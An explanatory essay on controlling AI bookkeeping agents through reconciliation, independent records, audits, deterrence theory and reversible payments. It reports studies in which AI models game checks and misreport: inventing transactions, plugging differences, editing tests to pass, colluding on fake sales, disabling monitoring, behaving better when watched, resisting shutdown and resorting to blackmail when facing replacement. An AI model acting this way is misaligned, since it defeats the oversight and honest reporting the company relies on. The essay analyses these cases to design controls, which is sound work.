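Suppose that on June 30 the ledger shows $3,072,110 in our company's bank account, while the bank statement shows $3,214,650. Most of the gap comes from timing. The agent entered $186,400 of payments on June 30 that the bank processed on July 1, and the ledger includes a $42,000 customer payment that had not yet reached the bank. The bank also charged a $60 fee that nobody had entered in the ledger. The employee doing the reconciliation adjusts each balance for the items missing from it.

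| | Bank statement | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on June 30 | $3,214,650 | $3,072,110 |
| Payments the bank has yet to process | −$186,400 | |
| Deposit on its way to the bank | +$42,000 | |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | | −$60 |
| Adjusted balance | $3,070,250 | $3,072,050 |

The adjusted balances should be equal, but the ledger is $1,800 too high. An old bookkeeping trick is to check whether the difference is a multiple of nine. Dropping a zero produces a difference of nine times the wrong figure, and swapping two neighboring digits, writing 10*b* + *a* for 10*a* + *b*, produces a difference of 9(*a* − *b*). This is only a hint, because one whole number in nine is a multiple of nine anyway. Here, $1,800 ÷ 9 is $200, so the employee looks for a $200 entry that should have been $2,000.

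The ledger contains a $200 payment to the carton supplier, but the bank statement shows $2,000 under the same reference. The supplier's invoice is for $2,000, so the agent dropped a zero when it entered the payment. The employee corrects the entry, after which the balances agree.

The employee also has to match individual payments, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If the agent entered one payment $500 too high and another $500 too low, the adjusted balances would still agree. The timing differences need to be checked again in July. A thief who had taken $10,000 could hide the loss by listing a fictitious $10,000 deposit as on its way to the bank, and only the deposit's failure to arrive would reveal the theft.

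### What makes a reconciliation work

The record used to check the agent's ledger, like the evidence for a management review, has to come from someone other than the agent. If the agent kept its own list of payments, that list would probably repeat any mistake in its ledger entries.

The person or agent that prepared the first record must also be unable to alter the second. A bank statement comes from the bank, but if the agent downloads it and passes it on as a spreadsheet, the employee has to trust that the agent didn't change it. The employee should get the statement directly from the bank.

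Someone has to explain every difference. An employee in a hurry could post the $1,800 to "miscellaneous expenses," which makes the balances agree but leaves the error in place. Accountants call this kind of entry a plug.

The comparison also has to happen soon enough to be useful. If the employee finishes June's reconciliation on July 10, a wrong payment made on June 1 can go unnoticed for 39 days, during which the agent makes roughly 13,000 more payments. A bank feed, which downloads transactions automatically, would let the company compare records every day. AI may also help shorten the delay. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants using AI bookkeeping tools finished the month-end accounts 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality.

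### What both records can miss

Suppose a fraudster persuades an employee to add a fake supplier to the approved list, and the agent pays the supplier's $2,000 invoice. The ledger and the bank statement both show a $2,000 payment, so they reconcile even though the payment should not have been made.

Two companies' books can also match when the transaction makes no commercial sense. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run simulated firms that grow, roast and sell coffee. In one experiment, they told the agents running two rival roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue within 30 days or be replaced. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, the agents arranged to sell each other coffee at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 of revenue. Every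 sale in one firm's ledger matched a purchase in the other's.

The scheme required the other company's agent to agree to the trade, and a company can't count on that agent to refuse. With GPT-6 Astra still running the first roaster, Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted such a trade in all three runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused, objecting in one reply that the swap would "book revenue that has no real economic substance."

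A market price from outside the pair did expose the problem. Sugiura and colleagues also tried a profit target, under which the agents could gain by swapping goods at absurd prices and keeping them in stock at those values. When the simulation instead valued leftover stock at recent market prices, ignoring trades between firms that had sold to each other, the number of runs with inflated trades between two GPT-6 Astra agents fell from three to one. But an outside price is useful as a second record only if the agents can't influence it, and these agents then found a way to do so. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and traded it with each other at the highest price the valuation allowed.

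Even a payment record that no single party can rewrite has these limits. Gong and colleagues examined 1,700 transactions on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can inspect. They concluded that such a ledger can show whether and when a payment settled, but not whether the institution properly authorized it or whether the buyer received anything in return.

Reconciliation cannot detect events that are missing from both records. In one of COSO's cases, an accounting team used AI to estimate expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the monthly cost. No invoice had arrived and no money had left the bank, so a bank reconciliation would not have revealed the omission. The team caught it at month-end by asking why expenses differed from what it expected.

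### Why auditors contact banks directly

Outside auditors need independent records even more than the company's own staff do, because the client supplies most of the documents they see. They use confirmations, which are written replies from a bank, customer or other third party to the auditor's questions. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, states that evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. For cash held at a bank, auditors should obtain a confirmation or directly access the bank's information.

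The auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies. If a request or reply passed through the client, the client could change it, and the auditor would again be relying on the client's documents. The PCAOB lists warning signs, such as a reply from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to. If the bank sends its reply to the client by mistake, the auditor has to ask the bank to send it again, directly to the auditor. Auditors may use an electronic service to carry the messages, but not if the client can override the service's safeguards.

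Auditors have got this wrong often enough to be penalized, even though it sounds elementary. When the PCAOB adopted the standard, it cited continuing inspection findings and enforcement actions, including for failures to keep control of the process (Federal Register, 2023).

A request can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that a blank form may give more reliable evidence, though fewer recipients may answer because it takes more work. The weakest kind of request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Auditors can't rely on these requests alone, because a missing reply could mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter.

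Confirmation would not have uncovered the coffee trades, because the rival firm could have truthfully confirmed every sale. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider what they know about a respondent's motives and objectivity. It also tells them to consider confirming the terms, including any side agreements, of unusual transactions that carry a significant risk.

### The Danish tax experiment

Tax authorities have long used outside records, and a Danish experiment shows how much less people cheat on income that someone else reports. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest.

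Some income, such as wages, reaches the tax authority through a third party as well as through the taxpayer. Other income, such as a self-employed builder's cash sales, may appear only on the taxpayer's own return. In the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income reported by third parties and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income. A rough calculation from these figures gives

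*overall evasion rate = 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%*

By this estimate, the 5% of income without an outside record accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

The study randomized who was audited but not who earned which kind of income, so some of the gap may come from differences between wage earners and self-employed people. But differences in honesty would have to be enormous to explain a rate more than 100 times higher. It seems much more likely that most wage earners report accurately because a false figure would not match their employer's. The true gap could be even larger, since audits miss income that auditors can't trace, and cash is especially hard to trace.

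This effect has two parts. The tax authority can detect a mismatch, and taxpayers who know this don't try to create one. A company can also detect an AI agent's mismatches by comparing records, whatever the agent expects, but it shouldn't assume that the prospect of detection will deter the agent.

### Which records count as independent of an agent

An agent's log of its actions, or its summary of a day's work, is useful for deciding what to check, but it is not evidence that the work was right. An agent that forgets to enter a payment in the ledger may also omit it from the log for the same reason, and a dishonest agent could make the two agree. OpenAI has reported cases in which AI agents disabled monitoring and then misreported what they had done.

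| Record | Who produces it | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log or summary | The agent | Where to start looking | Whatever the agent misunderstood or omitted |
| Bank feed | The bank | Payments that the agent entered wrongly or not at all | Whether the company owed the money |
| Supplier statement | The supplier | Invoices that the agent ignored | Errors that the supplier shares or prefers not to mention |
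| Protected system log | Software outside the model | Actions through the tools that the software covers | Actions by any other route |

A supplier statement lists the invoices and payments on a supplier's account with the company. It can expose an error that the bank reconciliation misses. Suppose the company owes the carton supplier $2,000, but the agent pays a printing company instead and records the payment under the carton supplier. The amounts in the bank statement and the company's books match, but the carton supplier's next statement still shows $2,000 unpaid. The printing company's statement should show an unexpected credit. Suppliers are quicker to report an underpayment than an overpayment, so the company should request statements regularly instead of waiting for complaints. An employee should receive them in a mailbox that the agent can't access, so that the agent can't alter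 them. Auditors collect their own confirmations for the same reason.

A system log is independent only if the agent can't write to it, edit it or switch it off. For example, the software that passes on the agent's payment requests could record each one in storage that the agent's login can't access. Gong and colleagues point out that neither a payment receipt nor an authorization record is enough to prove that an authorized payment happened, so the company needs both. They also caution that even complete records of the controlled system can't prove that nothing happened outside it. An agent with a login to the bank's website that the company has forgotten about could make payments that would appear in the bank feed but not in the log.

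An agent's notes to itself deserve particular caution. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests agents on running a simulated company's finances. The agent's conversation history resets every month, and only its notepad carries information forward. If our agent worked this way and wrongly noted that it had reconciled June, it would begin July trusting that note.

### How well language models keep books

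A company might also ask the agent to do the reconciliation. In 2025, AI researchers at Penrose Labs tested this by having language models close the books for a real software company, using a year of its financial data. Closing the books means finalizing a period's accounts, which includes reconciling them.

According to Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct the mistakes. Penrose also found models inventing transactions to make the balances agree. Accuracy declined partly because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances, including any errors in them.

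Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still make frequent mistakes in newer tests. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, no model scored above 85% on the vendor's accounting tasks. These average scores don't give an error rate for supplier invoices, which are simpler than much of an accountant's work.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, none of them now among the newest, on bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents for invented businesses. For 480 of the bundles, the models had to write the ledger entries and produce a balance sheet, the summary of what a business owns and owes. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time.

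Four of the models were much better at writing the entries than at adding them up. When ordinary software calculated the balance sheet from a model's entries, the result was right 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the balance sheet the model had reported. The obvious remedy is to have the agent propose entries and accounting software calculate the balances.

In a smaller test of one model, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount still cited the wrong documents. An employee who tried to trace a payment back to its invoice would often have found the wrong invoice.

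The other 230 bundles contained deliberate contradictions, such as an invoice whose total didn't match its lines. The right answer was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. On a smaller set drawn from both kinds of bundle, Tumpati and colleagues had software tell three models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, and let them try again. This made the balance sheets exactly right 30 to 33 percentage points more often, but it made the models worse at identifying contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate at this fell by 52 points, Qwen 3's by 17, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 13, though the drop for Gemini was not statistically significant. The feedback pushed the models to make the figures agree when they should have reported the contradiction.

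If a company tells an agent only to eliminate the difference between the company's books and the bank's record, the agent can comply by entering a plug, an unsupported amount that makes the two match. This is a serious problem because reconciliation is meant to find differences that somebody needs to explain. The company should let the agent search for explanations and suggest corrections, but have it leave a difference open when the documents don't explain it. An employee or separate software should then check the suggested corrections against the bank's record.

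### Posting matches automatically

COSO's reconciliation agent may post a match by itself only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and it finds no exceptions to company policy. It sends everything else to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. Suppose a company used such an agent to match 10,000 bank payments a month with ledger entries, and the agent posted 9,500 matches and sent the other 500 payments to the queue. If 99.5% of the automatic matches were right, about 48 would be wrong each month.

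A wrong match can hide an error because it removes both items from the list of differences. If the agent paid $2,000 to the printing company but recorded the payment under the carton supplier, a rule that compared only dates and amounts would match the payment to that entry with high confidence. The rule should also require the payee and payment reference to agree, which ordinary software can check without a confidence score.

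COSO warns of "threshold creep," in which a company gradually lowers the threshold for automatic matching and automates too much. If lowering the threshold cut the exceptions queue from 500 items to 200, the department would look more efficient, and the additional wrong matches would not appear on anyone's list. A threshold that is too strict is much easier to notice. In another of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting sent many matches to the exceptions queue and delayed the month-end accounts by two days, which gave the staff a strong reason to find the cause.

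COSO's remedies include periodically redoing reconciliations by hand, keeping a full record of unattended postings, and tracking how often someone reverses them. The manual check should start from the bank's transactions, because an employee who starts from the agent's matches may simply agree with them.

### Actions that leave no outside record

Payments are unusually easy to reconcile because a bank records every one for its own purposes. For many other things an agent does, the company has no outside record it can readily check. If the agent records the cartons as office furniture, the bank statement won't reveal the error, because it still shows $2,000 paid to the right supplier. If the agent decides a suspicious invoice is fine and tells no one, no outside party records the decision. If it promises the carton supplier a two-year contract in a chat, the supplier has a record, but the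 company may not see it until there is a dispute.

To check changes to its own data, the company can create the second record itself. It could copy the order and delivery records every night to storage the agent can't reach, then compare each copy with the previous one and check that each change was approved. This would reveal an order price that rose from $5.00 to $5.50 without approval.

Reading a file leaves it unchanged, so comparing copies would not reveal that the agent had read the supplier list. Only a log of who opened the file could show that, and the log would not show what the agent did with the information.

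## Deterrence when the agent faces no personal consequences

When employees know that a manager reads the log of who opened the company's supplier list, they may decide that copying the list isn't worth the risk. This deterrence accounts for much of the value of reviewing and auditing people's work. It requires a worker who expects to suffer if caught, but an AI agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose.

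### Becker's model of deterrence

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, Becker assumes that people weigh an offense as they weigh any other choice. They commit it if they expect to be better off than they would be spending their time on something else. The expected benefit of the offense is

*expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

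where *Y* is the gain, *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is neutral about risk, and so values a 20% chance of $10,000 at exactly $2,000, this simplifies to *Y − pf*. If the alternative is to gain nothing, the penalty deters when

*gain < chance of being caught × penalty*

Suppose a clerk could gain $10,000 by paying a fake invoice. The chance of getting caught is 20%, and getting caught would cost the clerk $60,000 in fines and lost wages. The expected penalty is $12,000, so the theft isn't worth it. If the chance fell to 15%, the expected penalty would be $9,000, and a clerk without scruples would go ahead. If there were no penalty for getting caught, the expected penalty would be zero even if the company caught every theft.

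Making a thief return the money is rarely enough to deter theft. If a clerk who stole $10,000 had a 20% chance of being caught and would then only have to repay it, the clerk would still come out $8,000 ahead on average.

Detection and punishment can substitute for each other, but detection is usually more expensive because it takes up auditors' time. Becker suggests that this is why some governments have caught few offenders and punished them severely. Companies do something similar when they check a sample. Suppose our company checks 200 of its 10,000 monthly payments, or 2%, and a clerk caught stealing would lose a career worth $150,000. The expected penalty for a fake invoice is then $3,000, more than the $2,000 an average invoice would bring in. The sample also discourages theft from the 9,800 unchecked payments, because the clerk doesn't know which ones they are. If the worker has nothing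 to lose, it doesn't discourage theft from those payments.

Becker measures the cost of prison to an offender as lost earnings plus the value of lost consumption and freedom. For an AI agent, all of these are zero. Becker also allows for differences in people's willingness to break the law, and a model's training may make it unwilling to steal, but the company then depends on that training.

### Actors who cannot pay

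People with few assets present a milder version of the same problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Such a person has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up risky activities.

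In Shavell's model, people who must pay for every accident take less care the poorer they are, and none below a certain level of assets. An agent that owns nothing is the extreme case, so raising the fine from $30,000 to $30 million would make no difference to it.

### Field evidence that audits deter people

Deterrence is hard to measure because prevented misconduct leaves no evidence. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured it with an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely examine their projects. The other villages kept the usual audit chance of about 4%. Auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked shame and lost votes, though prosecutions were rare.

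To estimate the theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to see how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Surveyors also collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. In villages with the usual audit chance, 27.7% of the reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The exact percentages depend on how much material is normally lost during construction, which Olken estimated by building four short test roads.

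The reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after the engineers had finished measuring, and Olken found no significant difference in the effect between the two groups. Corrections by the auditors therefore can't explain much of the reduction.

Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and seldom proved theft. Punishment was therefore much less likely than an audit. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

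Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has run a permanent program to audit municipalities chosen by public lottery, and some have been chosen more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. In a 2017 manuscript of the study, they used a model of mayors' and voters' behavior to estimate why corruption fell. They attributed 72% of the reduction to the legal costs of corruption, 28% to mayors' concern about re-election, and less than 1% to voters replacing corrupt mayors with better ones. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that the audits reduced corruption mainly because mayors faced personal consequences.

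The manuscript also distinguishes corruption from mismanagement, and past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that uses an agent, because most wrong invoices are mistakes, and fear of punishment may not prevent many of those. Losing deterrence matters most for deliberate misconduct.

Even people with careers at stake don't always respond to audits. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* studied how the Brazilian audits affected bureaucrats. In the short run, it found improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

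### What detection achieves when the worker is an AI agent

Catching a dishonest clerk can help a company in four ways, and deterrence is only one of them.

| Benefit of detection | With a dishonest clerk | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring misconduct | The clerk's colleagues see the dismissal and hold back | Works only if the prospect of a penalty changes the model's choices |
| Removing the offender | The clerk can no longer make payments | Another copy of the same model has the same tendencies |
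| Recovering the loss | The clerk or the recipient may repay | Only the recipient can repay |
| Learning | The company repairs the weakness that the clerk exploited | The company can apply one repair to every copy |

Removing an offender helps only if the replacement is better. If one employee in 100 would steal, a dismissed thief's replacement is probably honest. But if a company cancels the login of an agent that stole and starts another copy with the same model and prompt, the new copy is just as likely to steal. The company has to change the model, the prompt or the permissions. It can make that change for all its agents at once, whereas dismissing one clerk does nothing about a colleague with the same habits.

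Learning from errors may work better with agents than with clerks. After finding a bad payment, the company can give the agent the same invoice 50 times, change one sentence in the prompt and see whether the error goes away. A clerk would remember the invoice and know what the test was for.

Deterrence affects how a company should time its checks. A review at the end of the month can deter a clerk nearly as well as one the next morning, as long as the clerk expects it. If an AI agent doesn't respond to the prospect of review, the review has no benefit until someone finds an error.

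### Retraining, shutdown and replacement as penalties

Companies and developers can retrain a model, shut it down or replace it, and these measures can look like punishments. They would deter misconduct only if they frustrated some goal of the model's and the model expected them and took them into account when choosing what to do.

Retraining is normally a correction that changes the model's tendencies whether or not the model objects. The prospect of retraining would deter only a model that wants to keep its present goals, and that model could protect them either by behaving well or by hiding its misconduct. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories of crime to AI, warns that a training penalty may teach evasion unless developers keep the behavior they penalize separate from the signals they monitor. For example, penalizing a model for writing down a plan to cheat may teach it to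 cheat without writing down the plan.

The threat of shutdown deters a model only if the model has a reason to keep running. An unfinished task can be reason enough, without anything like a fear of death, because the agent can't finish it once someone turns it off. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes tests that insert a shutdown request into an agent's work and give the agent a way to verify that the request is genuine. Some agents that carried on gave putting the task first as a reason. Such an agent has no reason to avoid shutdown once its task is finished, so the threat won't deter it from breaking a rule if doing so lets it finish first.

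Some evidence suggests that threatening shutdown has little effect on current models. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. The instructions said to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one.

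Ozer and Nti threatened models with shutdown as pressure to succeed, and expected the threat to increase cheating. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. Three models from other developers cheated in 68% of attempts without added pressure and in 67% under the threat. If avoiding shutdown had strongly influenced these three models' behavior, they should have cheated more under the threat. Ozer and Nti didn't test shutdown as a punishment for cheating, but a model unaffected by the threat in their test may well be unaffected by that one too.

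Clear instructions worked much better. When Ozer and Nti added instructions saying that the specification took priority over the tests and that models could report a conflict, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from how the models interpreted conflicting instructions. If an agent breaks a rule, the company should check whether the prompt also rewards breaking it before looking for a suitable penalty.

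The threat of replacement can deter a model only if the model prefers to do the work itself or expects its successor to pursue different goals. Threatening such a model can be dangerous. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models in a simulated workplace sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Newer models may behave differently, but any penalty that an agent wants to avoid also gives it a reason to interfere with whoever imposes the penalty.

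The role a prompt assigns may affect what counts as a penalty. In a separate test of stated choices, Ozer and Nti asked models to imagine having human impulses, including self-preservation. Under that instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose an improper shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. When seven models answered as themselves, they chose a shortcut only once in 700 dilemmas.

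*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect of role in a simulated society of AI agents. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. This evidence comes mostly from one agent with an unusual assignment. Still, an agent told to clear every invoice by Friday might treat a warning as one more obstacle.

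### Fines that fall on the company

An agent may also respond to a penalty that someone else would pay. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a printer toner supplier. A regulation required an environmentally certified supplier for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Breaking the rule would therefore save the company $2,400, but the company would have to pay any fine.

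When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

Becker's model fits the last two results. A $2,400 fine could offset the saving only if the company were certain to be caught, while a $7,200 fine would more than offset it at any chance above one in three. But the model doesn't account for the agent's compliance when there was no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centers, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price for being late.

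Models varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in every trial with the small fine, while Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48%. Each of these figures comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little. In another test, which used the small fine and worded the rule as a neutral statement, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had paid a fine raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. With the same wording and fine, an urgent deadline reduced all 12 models' compliance to 9% or less.

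Deterrence can therefore influence an agent that faces no consequences itself, because the agent may weigh costs on the company's behalf. Our company could use this by telling its agent what a wrong payment costs. But such an agent may also break any rule whose penalty seems small. It is safer to write the rule as an absolute requirement, leave small fines out of the prompt and have software enforce the rule.

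### Behavior when models believe someone is watching

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all six models it examined represent the two situations differently internally. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't establish that the models act on the difference.

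A model's suspicion is sometimes explicit in its output. In a pilot for Ozer and Nti's study, one of the researchers questioned chatbots through accounts with memory of earlier conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded, "Is this connecting to your reward hacking paper?"

In the programming experiment, Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. The notice threatened no penalty. These are the results for the five models that cheated:

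| Model | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The planned analysis found no statistically significant overall effect after correction for multiple tests, and the comparisons by model were exploratory. The fall for Kimi is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the notice may have worked by reminding the model of the rules rather than by making it expect punishment.

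The models' explanations of why they would refuse a shortcut did not match how the auditor notice affected their behavior. Qwen and DeepSeek often cited the risk of being caught or of damaging their standing, yet the notice barely changed what they did. GPT-5.6 mostly gave moral reasons and never cited deterrence, but it cheated less when it expected an auditor.

A company can measure how a notice that someone will review the payments affects its own agent by running the same invoices with and without it. If the notice helps, it costs almost nothing to keep. But a model that behaves better when observed will also do better on the company's tests than in daily work. If our agent behaved like Kimi, a test it recognized might show a 43% rate of cheating when the true rate was 95%. Test invoices therefore need to look like real ones and arrive through the same mailbox.

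### Consequences for the people and firms that deploy agents

The people who put an agent to work can still be punished even though the agent can't. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer still have to sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that courts, contracts and regulation still apply to the organizations that run agents. In one of its studies, an operator, not an agent, did the cheating.

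Economists have a similar remedy for human workers who can't pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm its employees cause. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that the employer has assets at stake and can control the employee's conduct. Pommey (2026) studies a firm where a principal hires an agent to prevent accidents. A standard theorem holds that it doesn't matter how a regulator divides the penalties between them. Pommey shows that the theorem fails when the agent can't pay, and that the best regulation may then put the whole penalty on the principal.

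Our company already has a strong reason to prevent wrong payments, because it bears most of the loss. Liability matters more when the harm falls on others, for example if the agent leaks suppliers' bank details.

The company must also be able to control the agent. As Okamoto and colleagues summarize it, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, uses the law and economics of agency to analyze this problem, including the difficulties that arise when agents know things their principals don't, have discretion over how to act, and face conflicting loyalties. A manager who is responsible for the agent's payments has a reason to reduce the risk, but can't do so without being able to see the agent's logs, change its limits or turn it off.

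A small firm may itself be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes, and the legal rule then affects how careful the firm is. Suppose a firm with $100,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 20% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm to others. Better controls would be worthwhile if they cost $15,000 a year and halved that chance, because they would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year.

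Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, up to everything it owns. The controls would reduce its expected payment from $20,000 to about $10,000, so it wouldn't spend $15,000 on them. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the controls count as proper care, buying them reduces its expected payment from $20,000 to zero, so the firm buys them. Shavell finds that negligence rules generally work better than strict liability when assets are low, though they also fail when the firm owns very little.

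Shavell also considers compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements and direct safety regulation, which acts before any harm occurs. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, in Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes no care. An insurer could verify an agent's payment limits and access rights more easily than its motives, so it could offer lower premiums to firms that use these mechanical controls, which work without deterrence.

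### Giving AI systems something to lose

Another response is to give AI systems something to lose. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts. An agent with savings could pay a fine, and one with valuable contracts would have a reason to keep its word.

Under models of deterrence, an agent with a 20% chance of being caught would have to risk losing more than $50,000 to be deterred from stealing $10,000. For accidental harm, Shavell (2005) shows that people have the right incentives when their assets are at least equal to the harm they might cause. An agent that could send out $1.5 million in a day would need a very large account.

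The agent would also have to value the money, which means having uses for it beyond the current task. A developer could train a model to increase its own balance, but that would give it a motive for theft that it may not have had before. Assigning ownership would also be difficult. If 1,000 copies of a model shared one account, each would have little reason to protect it. Giving each copy its own account wouldn't help much if the copies last only an afternoon, because they would have little reason to value the money. And an agent with money could buy computing power or pay someone to help it get around some of the company's access restrictions.

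A company could instead set aside its own money as a bond, which anyone harmed by the agent could claim. The risk of losing the bond would give the company a reason to control the agent, even if the agent had no use for money.

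## Correction and the need for reversible actions

A bond can compensate people after an agent has harmed them, but it is usually cheaper to undo the harm or keep it small. Suppose that on a Tuesday morning an employee at our company notices that the agent has paid 40 bills for rent and services twice, at a cost of $80,000. Correcting this takes five steps:

1. Stop the agent by cancelling its login.
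2. Contain the damage. The agent may have scheduled more duplicates for Friday, and cancelling its login doesn't cancel those, so someone has to remove them from the payment queue.
3. Reverse the records, so that the ledger shows $80,000 owed to the company.
4. Recover the money from the suppliers or through the banks.
5. Repair the cause. Here, the software's duplicate check doesn't run on invoices that the agent posts through the API, so the company adds a check of its own.

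The company can stop the agent, clear the queue and correct its books without anyone's permission, but it can recover the money only if 40 suppliers or their banks cooperate. It must also finish the repair before restarting the agent, or the duplicates will return.

### Reversing a record and reversing its effect

A company can always correct its own books. Accountants leave the wrong entry in place and post an opposite one. The ledger then shows both the error and the correction, but the new entry doesn't bring back any money already paid out.

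*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, similarly distinguishes what an agent knows and believes from the changes it has made in the world. Software can reset an agent's memory to an earlier point, but whether anyone can undo its changes to the world depends on what it did.

Even a wrong record can have effects that outlast its correction. If the ledger understates the company's debts by $1 million for a week, and the chief financial officer spends the apparent surplus on a machine, correcting the ledger doesn't undo the purchase.

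Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. The table ranks some common actions from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Action | Who can undo it | For how long | What the company may still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ledger entry | The company | Until someone posts it | Almost nothing |
| Deleted file with a separate backup | The company | As long as it keeps the backup | Work done since the last backup |
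| Card payment | The card issuer, through a dispute | Typically 120 days | The money, if the seller wins the dispute |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The banks, for certain errors | 5 banking days in the US, 10 for most errors in euro transfers | Money the recipient has already moved |
| Instant payment | The recipient or its bank, if willing | No guaranteed period | All of it, if they refuse |
| Deleted file without a backup | Nobody | Never | The file, unless staff can rebuild it |
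| Disclosed secret | Nobody | Never | The secrecy |

Disclosing a secret is the hardest action to reverse because the company can't know how many people have copied it. The company can make a leaked password worthless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a leaked list of the prices it pays.

### Getting a payment back

In the United States, ordinary bank transfers run through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, whose rules come from the organization Nacha. According to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement, and the sender may use it only for listed errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong recipient or a wrong amount. The 40 duplicate payments would qualify, but the $500 for missing cartons would not, because the company paid the amount it meant to pay. If the sender reverses a payment for an unlisted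 reason, the recipient's bank may return the reversal.

The sender's bank can also ask for a payment back for any reason, under a more recent Nacha rule that J.P. Morgan's *Compliance Dates* summarizes. The recipient's bank has ten business days to respond, but it does not have to return the money.

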